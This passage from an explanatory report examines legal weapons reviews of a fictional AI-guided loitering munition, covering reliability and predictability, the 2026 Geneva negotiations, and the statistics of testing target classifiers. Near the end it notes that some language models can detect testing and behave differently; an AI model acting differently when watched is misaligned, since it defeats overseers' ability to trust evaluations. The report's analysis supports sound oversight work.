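It is less clear what a reviewer should do when even that much is unknown. According to Lawand, the rules on attacks bear on a review "to the extent that" the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects allow a judgement. A government keen to buy a weapon might read this as letting the reviewer leave those rules to commanders if the effects are hard to foresee. A stricter reviewer would refuse approval until someone shows that the weapon can be used lawfully. The lenient reading is tolerable for a weapon that a soldier aims, but the strict one makes more sense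 for the loitering munition, because no commander can apply the rules again after launch.

### Reliability, predictability and explainability

People often use reliability, predictability and explainability interchangeably, but they require different evidence. Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee its behavior and effects in given circumstances. Explainability is how far people can get a true and usable account of why it produced a particular output.

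A system can be reliable without being very predictable. If the classifier labels 995 out of 1,000 vehicles correctly in trials, and nobody can find a pattern in the five mistakes, the army knows the overall error rate but can't tell a commander which vehicles or places to avoid. If all five mistakes had involved lorries with long loads on the roof, the rate would be the same, but the army could tell the commander to keep the munition away from timber yards.

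A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable. A classifier that fails whenever snow covers the ground is one example. A reviewer could approve that weapon on the simple condition that the army not use it when there is snow on the ground. The classifier with five unexplained mistakes performs better on average, but it is harder to write conditions for.

People can also predict things that they can't explain. Doctors knew from long experience what aspirin did and at what dose, and they prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Some systems are easy to explain but hard to predict. A munition programmed to dive on the hottest object in view follows a simple rule, but nobody can foresee what the hottest object in a given valley will be on a given day. It might be a civilian object, such as a baker's oven.

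*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, further divides predictability into the consistency of a system's technical performance and its operators' ability to anticipate its individual actions. A system may perform as it has in the past and still act in ways its operators cannot anticipate, because its actions also depend on what it encounters in the field. The hottest-object munition, for example, would perform consistently, but its operators would struggle to anticipate its individual actions.

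Some definitions blur these distinctions. At the Geneva talks in September 2026, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a system's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use, according to the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). In the same proposal, explainability meant understanding the system's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions. The representative also defined traceability as recording and preserving what the system took in and did, and being able to reconstruct it later. Such records help an investigator after an attack, but they help a reviewer only if they come from trials or earlier operations.

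Predictability matters most in a weapons review because the review is a forecast of the weapon's effects. Reliability figures help reviewers make that forecast. Whether the law also requires an explanation of the system's behavior is a separate dispute, but a reviewer may want one anyway as a reason to trust the forecast.

### Where weapons law sets numbers

Weapons law sometimes specifies exactly how well a device must work. The clearest example is the Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement on mines and booby-traps. It sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or fired from artillery, which are hard to map and recover. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that switches it off, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working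 as a mine after 120 days.

So if an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 may still be there after a month, but no more than 10 may still work after four months. The limits also determine how reliable the backup must be. If self-destruction fails in the full 10 per cent of mines allowed, the backup can fail in no more than 1 per cent of those, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

A reviewer can apply these limits without much legal argument, because engineers can test compliance by activating a large sample of mines, waiting, and counting the failures. The states that negotiated the annex could agree on numbers because a timer behaves much the same in any field, and because they had narrowed the question to how long the danger lasts. The limits don't address who steps on a mine during the first 30 days, or the mine's inability to distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

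More often the law sets only a standard, and a court has to apply it to the figures for a particular weapon. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did this in its 2007 trial judgment against Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs whose forces had fired rockets at Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. The rocket, the M-87 Orkan, was unguided and had a maximum range of 50 kilometres. Its cluster warhead held 288 bomblets, which spread over about two hectares. At maximum range, the rocket could stray about 1,000 metres in any direction.

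A circle with a radius of 1,000 metres covers about 3.1 square kilometres, more than 150 times the area that the bomblets from one rocket would hit. Whoever fired the rocket couldn't choose which two hectares of the city it struck. The judges found that the forces had fired from the extreme of the rocket's range, where it could not hit specific targets. They called it an indiscriminate weapon whose use in a densely populated area would cause severe casualties.

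The judgment shows how a court can use technical data of the kind the ICRC guide lists. It is less useful to a reviewer in borderline cases, because the judges did not say how much dispersion would have been acceptable. They didn't need to, since an error of a kilometre in a capital city far exceeds any plausible limit. They relied on the firing range and the place as well as the design, so they might have reached a different finding if the same rocket had been fired from 20 kilometres at a tank column in open country.

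### How often may a classifier be wrong?

Software that selects targets has no numerical limit like the one for mines, and the simplest solution would be to set one. States could agree, for example, that a classifier may mislabel no more than one civilian vehicle in 200.

The danger also depends on how many civilian vehicles are around. Suppose the munition's classifier meets that limit exactly and recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles. The munition searches farmland where two armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones pass under its camera. On average, it will label 1.8 of the armoured vehicles correctly (0.9 × 2) and 2 of the civilian ones incorrectly (400 ÷ 200), so more than half of the vehicles it labels as armoured will be civilian. Over a desert with two armoured vehicles and ten civilian ones, the expected number of civilian mistakes falls to 0.05, and fewer than 3 per cent of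 the labelled vehicles are civilian. Because the classifier is the same in both places, a legal limit on its error rate alone would either permit a use that looks indiscriminate or forbid one that looks fairly safe. To be useful, the limit would have to apply to the weapon in a stated setting.

Another proposal is to compare the machine's performance with that of human soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry. On this view, it would be odd to ban a munition that makes half as many mistakes as the gunner it replaces. Reviewers using this comparison also wouldn't require perfection, which no army has achieved.

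A comparison between the weapon and a human gunner needs to specify the gunner, who could be a nervous conscript or a specialist with a radio and time to wait. A fair comparison would also have to include the choice to hold fire and look again, which is much of what makes a good soldier accurate. Armies have few reliable figures on how often their soldiers misidentify vehicles in combat, and a classroom test on a screen wouldn't reproduce the fear that Arkin's argument depends on.

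Averages can also hide how mistakes are distributed. Munitions running the same classifier share its mistakes, whereas forty gunners will tend to make different ones. If one munition misidentifies a common model of farm lorry, the others probably will too. A munition could also classify vehicles more accurately than the average soldier and still be unacceptable over busy farmland, as the example above shows, because a gunner who mislabelled one vehicle in 100 would be even more dangerous if allowed to fire on every first impression.

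The comparison could also be too strict. An army that doesn't use the munition might shell the area instead, and a shell can't distinguish vehicles at all. The rule on precautions covers the choice of means, so there is some legal basis for comparing the munition with the weapon forces would otherwise use. But a reviewer who used only that test could approve almost any weapon by choosing a bad enough alternative.

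The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes reducing the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and military radars, and banning their use against people. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning and a protected object by the afternoon, whereas a tank is far less likely to change status before the strike. The loitering munition is designed for targets of this kind. Under the restriction, its classifier would not have to determine how people are using a bus, but it could still mistake the bus for a tank.

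None of these proposals is generally accepted. The most workable is probably to state the civilian harm expected in each intended setting and compare it with the harm that trained troops and the available alternatives would cause there. The reviewer would refuse approval if the expected harm was too high in absolute terms, regardless of the comparison, though someone would still have to decide how much is too high.

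### The argument over four words in Geneva

States have tried to agree on wording for this at the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 128-member treaty that includes Amended Protocol II. In 2023 the treaty's members instructed the group to draft, by consensus, elements of a possible instrument, a text that might later become a treaty or a set of voluntary rules. From 2024, delegates worked on a draft that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

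The question was whether autonomous weapons should have to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, used none of these four words but contained two provisions with similar aims. The first would have prohibited using a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Under the second, states should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects by testing it, including in realistic simulations, and by training operators and commanders.

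According to Hankyoreh 21, by June 2026 the draft contained a provision that states should be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the weapon's operation sufficiently well. These requirements were also in the draft report that the chair circulated in July, and the ICRC urged states to keep them. It argued that the requirements, together with the ban on effects that forces cannot anticipate and limit, put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

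Delegates debated the paragraph on 2 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, shows that much of the discussion was about how demanding the wording should be. Singapore said that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, were still asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required. It wanted to restore "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Japan backed a French proposal to the same effect. Australia gave the best reason for a qualifier, arguing that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law.

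Australia's version is a usable test, even if "sufficiently" sounds evasive, because a reviewer can ask what a particular commander has to decide and whether the information supports that decision. Without the qualifier, the text could seem to demand perfect foresight. Turkey objected the next day that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was seeking absolute predictability, but that predictability was still important.

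Britain also wanted the word "sufficiently" in the text, but cautioned that "none of the terms predictable, explainable and traceable have distinct legal meaning", though it acknowledged that engineers and governments use them widely. It took "traceable" to mean that a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, and suggested that the text refer simply to explainability. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear.

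A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security answered part of this objection. The speaker argued that predictability may not be a separate legal requirement, but that the rules on precautions and proportionality depend on people being able to foresee the effects of an attack. The speaker accepted that the meanings of the words were uncertain and preferred to put their substance in different parts of the text. For traceability, the text would ask states to keep operational logs good enough to review what a weapon did. This seems better than a list of adjectives, because a reviewer can check whether a munition keeps logs more easily than lawyers can agree on whether it is traceable.

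On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair presented a revised draft that kept the disputed terms and added clarifications. He also softened the wording around them. He thought it difficult to guarantee that people understood the weapon, so states would now have to ensure only that it could be understood. This is a loss for a reviewer, because a file that some expert could understand is much less useful than one that the lawyer and the commander do understand.

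The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Hankyoreh 21 compared the published version with the June draft and found none of the four words in it. The ban on using weapons whose effects forces cannot anticipate and limit was also gone, as was a provision for reviewing later modifications that affect how a weapon selects targets. The chair's summary to a preparatory meeting the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is consistent with that account. He described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", and used none of the four words. At the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

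The deleted ban matters more to a legal review than the adjectives do. Israel had asked that the text mention only limiting effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not make lawful use depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States considered the ban redundant because another provision already required compliance with international law. Austria replied that the ban fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had previously objected to it.

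The wording of Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I gives Israel's position some support, because it refers to effects that forces cannot limit and does not mention anticipating them. An army can also limit some effects without anticipating them in detail, for instance by programming a munition never to leave an area five kilometres wide. But nobody can judge whether that area is small enough without some idea of what the munition will do inside it. Israel's test also depends on a good review, because much of the information available before an attack with an autonomous weapon can only come from people who studied the weapon earlier.

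The adopted text defines a lethal autonomous weapon by what it is "capable of" doing. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day that neither a system's design purpose nor its primary function decides whether it meets the definition. A drone that normally waits for a human to approve each target, but has a mode that skips this step, could therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its owner never plans to use that mode. A legal review, by contrast, judges expected use. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), warns that the definition might also cover sensors and software elsewhere in a network merely because they could contribute to a targeting decision. Sari suggests that states might then have to review them under Article 36, which would greatly increase the number of facts a reviewer needs.

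The report is not binding. Before it was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new obligations, that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its existing duties, and that nothing in it required states to share source code or training data. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

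The treaty's members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and Russia were among those opposing a mandate for one at the Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the legal news site Jurist reported. The conference instead gave the group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Delegates can try to restore the four words during that time. For now, reviewers have to work out from the older rules how much they need to know.

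### Five questions about the loitering munition

Suppose the fictional munition carries a two-kilogram armour-piercing warhead and can circle for 40 minutes, searching a square five kilometres on each side. The army expects to launch it against armoured columns in dry farmland, where the roads also carry lorries, tractors and buses. According to the manufacturer's figures used above, the classifier recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and mislabels one civilian vehicle in 200. To apply the legal tests, the reviewer would need to answer five questions.

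1. **What does it do to its targets and to others?** The reviewer needs to know what the warhead does to a vehicle and its crew, how far fragments travel, and what happens to people standing nearby. The answer should cover a drone that finds no target, and a strike on a vehicle that the classifier got wrong. A warhead that disables a tank may kill everyone on a bus.

2. **How often and how badly does it err?** The two kinds of error have different consequences. Missing one armoured vehicle in ten is mainly a military problem, while mislabelling civilian vehicles goes to the rule of distinction. The figure of one in 200 also treats an empty trailer and a full ambulance as equal mistakes. The reviewer should ask for separate figures for the vehicles whose loss would be worst, even if they are rare in the manufacturer's trials.

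3. **Under which conditions do those figures hold?** An error rate describes a classifier in particular terrain, light and weather, at a particular height, looking at particular kinds of vehicle. If the manufacturer ran its trials at noon over a desert range, the reviewer has learned little about dusk over farmland. The density of civilian traffic belongs on the list too.

4. **What does it do outside them, or when someone deceives it?** The munition might hold fire when it meets something unfamiliar, or it might choose the nearest label and dive. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a system that has learned to attack snow-covered military lorries and then strikes a civilian lorry under a white sheet. An enemy could also create such confusion deliberately, with decoys or paint. Since expected use in war includes an enemy who fights back, the reviewer can't dismiss deception as misuse.

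5. **Is the fielded version the one that people assessed?** The manufacturer may retrain the classifier between the trials and delivery, or update it in service, and a material change calls for a further review. Engineers can check for changes by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from all of the classifier's weights, and comparing the assessed version with the delivered one. A match is strong evidence that the weights are the same. It doesn't rule out a new camera that gives the classifier different pictures.

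## How much testing shows about failure rates

Trials are the most direct way to find out how often the munition's classifier errs. Without understanding the network's weights, testers can define a failure, choose trials that represent the expected use, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could be given that count.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sorts a classifier's results into true and false positives and true and false negatives. For the munition, a false positive is a civilian vehicle labelled as armoured, and a false negative is an armoured vehicle the classifier missed. Accuracy, the most familiar summary of these results, is the share of all labels that are correct. It can be badly misleading. In the guidebook's example,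 a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless, because it would never warn of an attack.

Suppose a manufacturer shows the classifier 1,000 armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones and reports 98 per cent accuracy. The classifier made 40 mistakes, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many were civilian vehicles labelled as armoured. It could be none, or it could be all 40, which is one in every 25 civilian vehicles shown. A lawyer needs to know that proportion, called the false-positive rate. Anyone reading a published figure for military target recognition should look for it too, along with the number of trials and the test conditions.

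The failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. If the camera takes 100 pictures of a lorry as the drone passes, and the drone dives the first time the classifier labels a picture "armoured vehicle", an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per picture could mean up to 1 in 100 per lorry. An engineer who reports the rate per picture has made a choice with legal consequences, perhaps without noticing. Vestner and Rossi (2021), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that the technical and legal assessments of such systems merge because someone has to translate the law into technical specifications. In the calculations below, a trial is one pass over one civilian vehicle, and a failure is a pass on which the munition would have attacked it.

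### What a clean run of trials supports

Suppose the classifier has a fixed probability *p* of failing on each pass. The chance that it gets one pass right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets *n* independent passes right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who have just seen *n* clean passes can ask how large *p* could be before such a run became implausible. By convention, they usually draw the line at a 5 per cent chance:

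(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For the munition, 300 passes without a failure support a rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such passes, and a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At 100 passes a day, those trials would take 3, 30 and 300 days.

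The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 per cent or more, 300 passes without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular classifier has a failure rate below 1 per cent. A more cautious reviewer could ask for 99 per cent confidence, which replaces the 3 with 4.6 and raises the minimum trial from 300 passes to 460.

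If the system fails once, testers need more passes to show that its failure rate is below a given level. The largest *p* at which seeing no more than one failure remains plausible is about 4.7/*n*. After one failure in 300 passes, the rate could be almost 1.6 per cent. The table gives the approximate number of passes needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Failures observed | To support a rate below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
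|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

Testers have to choose the size of the trial in advance. Suppose they run 300 passes, see one error, and decide to continue to 474, hoping to see no more errors. Under that policy, a classifier whose true error rate is exactly 1 per cent would pass the trial about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. A project team under pressure to deliver could raise that figure much further by repeatedly extending the trial.

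A claim that is only just true is also hard to prove. The munition's manufacturer puts the rate of mislabelled civilian vehicles at one in 200. A run of 600 passes without an error would support a rate below that, but if the true rate is exactly one in 200, testers should expect three errors in 600 passes and would get none only about one time in 20. They would do better to run a bigger trial and accept some errors. If they found 50 errors in 10,000 passes, for example, they could put the rate between about 0.37 and 0.66 per cent.

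### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the expected use, and that the system stays the same throughout.

Even in an honest trial, results can easily fail to be independent. If the range owns 30 civilian vehicles and the drone flies past each one 100 times, the trial has 3,000 passes. But if the classifier tends to classify the same lorry the same way every time, those passes contain little more information than 30 would. The bound on the failure rate could then be close to 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Flying ten drones doesn't help, since they all carry the same classifier.

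Representativeness is harder to check, because the bound applies only to the mix of scenes from which testers drew the trials, and the mix in the field may differ (a problem known as distribution shift). The European Defence Agency's *TAID Annex 03 Toolkits and Frameworks* calls it a significant issue that developers typically train and test models on only a few curated datasets. A test with no failures on such a dataset may only mean that the pictures were easy. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), similarly advises people who find no negative evidence to suspect that they haven't looked hard enough.

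Testers who concentrate on the mistakes they fear most can overstate the average error rate. Suppose they make half of 1,000 test passes over ambulances, and see ten errors on the ambulances and one on everything else. The error rate is 2 per cent for ambulances and 1.1 per cent overall. If ambulances make up only 1 per cent of real traffic, the correctly weighted overall rate is about 0.22 per cent. Both overall rates are useful, though the ambulance rate may matter more than either. A reviewer who receives only one overall rate needs to know whether it has been weighted.

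The assumption that developers are most likely to break is that the system stays fixed. Retraining the classifier changes *p*, so the old trials are evidence about a different system. If developers fix the cause of a failure, the 299 passes strictly no longer count, and the count restarts at zero. Retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability while learning a new one. For example, a classifier that has just learned to handle snow may have become worse at handling dust.

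The bound is useful for learned models because it doesn't require the classifier's performance to change smoothly from one condition to another. Testers of conventional weapons often pick a spread of conditions and interpolate between them. The US Department of Defense cautions that this tends to overestimate how predictable a machine-learning system is, because its worst failures may lie between the tested points. Randomly chosen trials avoid interpolation, but they measure only the average failure rate. For the worst case, the department recommends separate tests in which people or software search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

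Those searches for weaknesses don't produce a failure rate. If a search turns up a dozen paint schemes that make a lorry look armoured to the classifier, the reviewer learns that the weakness exists, but not how many lorries on the road have such paint. A search that finds nothing doesn't justify an upper bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate either, because its trials aren't a random sample of the expected use.

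### Why rare, severe errors are the hardest to bound

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met that limit would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing a single copy would be 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

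The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find, record how much the failure rate fell, and extrapolate the trend. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extended that trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

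Littlewood and Strigini, two other specialists in software reliability, published a paper the same year on the limits of validating very dependable software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites their paper alongside IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

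Clean trials give only modest assurance about later use. If testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely, then after *n* clean trials, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, that is roughly one half. So if the classifier correctly passes 3,000 civilian vehicles in trials and the army then uses it on another 3,000, there is about an even chance of at least one wrong attack. Testers could give better odds if they had good reasons, independent of the trials, to expect a low failure rate.

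A drone may need a failure rate far below 1 in 1,000, even if nobody expects it to be as reliable as an airliner's flight controls, because it can pass many civilian vehicles. Testing can readily show a rate of 1 in 1,000, which might be better than soldiers achieve. But if an army buys 1,000 munitions and each one passes 400 civilian vehicles, the classifier makes 400,000 judgements. To expect fewer than one wrong attack, the army needs a rate below 1 in 400,000, and it would take about 1.2 million test passes without a wrong attack to support that figure.

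The worst mistakes are also the least tested. Of 10,000 civilian vehicles in a trial, perhaps 20 are ambulances. If the classifier gets all 20 right, its error rate on ambulances could still be nearly 14 per cent. The overall error rate looks excellent because almost all the vehicles are cars and lorries. A useful estimate for ambulances would need many more passes over them.

A manufacturer might instead propose fitting a weapon with two classifiers and having it attack only when they agree. If each mislabels one civilian vehicle in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle only once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli rejected the equivalent argument for separately written programs, because experiments cannot establish that failures are independent at the very high reliability levels where engineers want to assume it. Two classifiers trained on similar pictures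 seem even less likely to fail independently. Requiring them to agree may well reduce errors, but testers would have to measure by how much by testing the pair as one system.

### Simulation and how to validate it

Running stored or computer-generated pictures through a classifier is far quicker than flying a drone. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing can sometimes make the required number of tests feasible. A system that receives one input a month in service, but can be tested on one in a tenth of a second, could in theory reach their billion-to-one target in 16 days. They doubted that this would help with real-time systems, partly because testers must also work out whether each answer was correct. For the munition, computing time is plentiful, but realistic, independent scenes with correct labels are scarce.

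A simulator supplies the labels automatically, since its programmers know which vehicle they put in the scene. It also allows trials that would be dangerous or impractical on a range, such as on a smoky, crowded market road at dusk, and it can search thousands of combinations for the unusual ones that cause failures. The US Department of Defense sees this as a main benefit, but lists several reasons why a simulation might mislead. It may lack some feature of the real environment that affects the model, or deliver sensor data with the wrong timing. Tests could also miss important failures if they don't run the weapon's actual software on its intended processors.

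People are poor judges of whether a simulated image is realistic enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), recommends validating synthetic data from the AI's perspective, because a model may rely on features that a human wouldn't. A rendered lorry could look perfect to an officer but lack the faint sensor noise that the classifier has learned to associate with lorries.

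One way to validate the simulator is to rebuild real trials inside it. Suppose the range staff fly 300 passes, engineers recreate each scene, and the classifier gives the real and simulated versions the same label every time. By the 3/*n* rule, the labels could still differ on up to 1 per cent of scenes. The real error rate can't exceed the simulated error rate plus this rate of disagreement. So even after a million clean simulated passes, the real error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, the same limit that 300 clean passes over real vehicles would give.

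Engineers can justify more confidence than that when they understand why a simulator matches reality, as they do for the flight of a shell but usually don't for a classifier. According to the guidebook, the available validation methods cannot cover regions where live data are absent and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Simulation is therefore better for finding failures, which testers can then try to reproduce on the range, than for proving that failures are rare.

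### What defence test guidance asks for

American guidance has become much more specific since late 2024. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, in which an independent organisation tries out a system under realistic conditions. It requires a test dataset that shares no examples with the development data and that the developers never see. Developers who can see the test data will, deliberately or not, adjust the model until it does well. The dataset must also contain unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.

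Other provisions would also help a reviewer. Testers must evaluate the consequences of possible errors, and realistic tests must include attempts to deceive the system and poison its data. Test plans must report measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of "armoured" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of armoured vehicles found), plus others tailored to the mission. None of those three is the false-positive rate, so a lawyer should ask for it while the plan is still a draft.

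The manual sets no maximum error rate. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the munition's classifier did. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for a targeting team.

The US Department of Defense has since added a companion, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers the earlier, developmental stage of testing. It notes that the government may have no right to feed pictures directly to a model inside a product it has bought. Testers would then have to fly the whole drone for every trial, which would make 30,000 trials infeasible.

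How closely project managers follow the AI-specific testing guidance may depend on which documents they read. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), the core testing guidance for the Pentagon's software acquisition route does not fully include the AI-specific material. Much of it is in supplementary guidance from the Chief Digital and AI Office, so a team could follow the core text fully and still miss it.

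Britain's JSP 936 comes closest to applying the logic of the failure-rate bound. Each project must set performance targets for its operating context and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. A weapon might need 99 per cent confidence, for example, and a maintenance scheduler 95. A separate team must use its own data to verify the model, covering edge cases and safe behaviour outside the intended conditions. After an update, the team must test both old and new behaviours.

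The directive also suggests that, where the existing standard is acceptable, it may be appropriate to show that a system performs at least as well as an existing approach. The more recent AI Practitioner's Handbook adds templates for documenting a model's performance and limitations. Its legal and ethical content was still being developed when Whittaker described it in *AI and Defence*.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, describes a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. If 100 classifiers all had a true error rate of 1 per cent and each was tested on 300 pictures, about five would make no mistakes by luck alone, so buyers should not assume that a model with a top score is better than the others. The ministry plans fuller tests before deployment, which will need to use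 pictures not used in the initial screening.

NATO has no common failure rate for its members to apply. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and expected to finish that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). JSP 936 still described the standard as under development in November 2024. NATO calls it a process standard, so a certificate would presumably show that a developer had followed good procedures, not how often the product is wrong. A newer scheme, an innovation badge, concentrates on testing equipment. The UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge* (2026) reports that the alliance has six test ranges and wants the badge to mean the same thing wherever the testing took place.

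### DARPA's search for guarantees

Some researchers would like to prove that a system is safe instead of counting its failures in tests. Existing tools can sometimes prove that no input within a stated range will make a neural network produce a dangerous output, and the guidebook cites one that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. The method works best when engineers can define the dangerous inputs exactly. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a bus in terms of pixels, so it isn't clear what engineers could prove about the munition.

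DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is funding a more ambitious attempt. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* sets out the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is capable of, when that capability will or won't appear, and why. The programme concentrates on generative AI, where such guarantees are especially difficult because a model may answer a question correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes two groups of teams, one developing the theory and the other testing it at scale. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced that the software company had won a $3.7 million contract to lead test and evaluation and build an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET.

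Shafto, the programme's manager, writes in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, that current evaluation offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Shafto says the talk will cover progress after a year of work and "promising avenues" towards guarantees, but does not announce a guarantee for any particular system. DARPA's own description of the programme gives only its aims.

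Success would help reviewers most with the generative systems that the Pentagon's test manual leaves out, but reviewers might still have to rely on the assumptions behind ordinary trials. Many mathematical results about learned models guarantee performance on new examples drawn from the same source as the old ones, so they depend on the same assumption of representativeness. A guarantee for farmland in any weather, with any traffic or enemy deception, would need a mathematical description of all those conditions, and writing one may be as hard as running the trials.

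### Which of the five questions trials can answer

Trials are well suited to answering the first question, about the weapon's physical effects, and the part of the second about how often errors occur. A few dozen warhead tests can show what happens to a vehicle and the people near it, because the physics is familiar. A few thousand independent passes can establish whether the classifier mislabels roughly one civilian vehicle in 100 or one in 1,000, but they are much less useful for predicting which of its rare mistakes will have terrible consequences.

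Testing can answer the third question, about the conditions under which those figures hold, but it requires many test passes. Four kinds of terrain, three of light and two of weather make 24 combinations. To support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each, testers would need about 72,000 passes without a failure. A reviewer could accept a looser bound for some combinations, or approve the munition only for those that have been tested adequately.

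On the fourth question, trials can show that the munition behaves badly in unfamiliar conditions or falls for a particular decoy, but they can't measure how often it will fail against tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet. Trials are also a poor way to answer the fifth question, whether the delivered version is the one that people assessed. The reviewer should compare the versions' digital fingerprints instead, because two versions of the classifier could label 3,000 test pictures identically and still differ on the next one.

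## Why test results may not hold in the field

The failure-rate bound holds only if the munition encounters the same mix of scenes in war as in trials, and it probably won't. The army may use it in another country in another season, the enemy will try to fool it, and engineers may connect it to systems it wasn't tested with. Some language models used in decision-support systems can also detect when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result.

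### New places and new weather

An overall error rate is an average of the rates in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

overall error rate = Σ (share of scenes in condition *c*) × (error rate in condition *c*)

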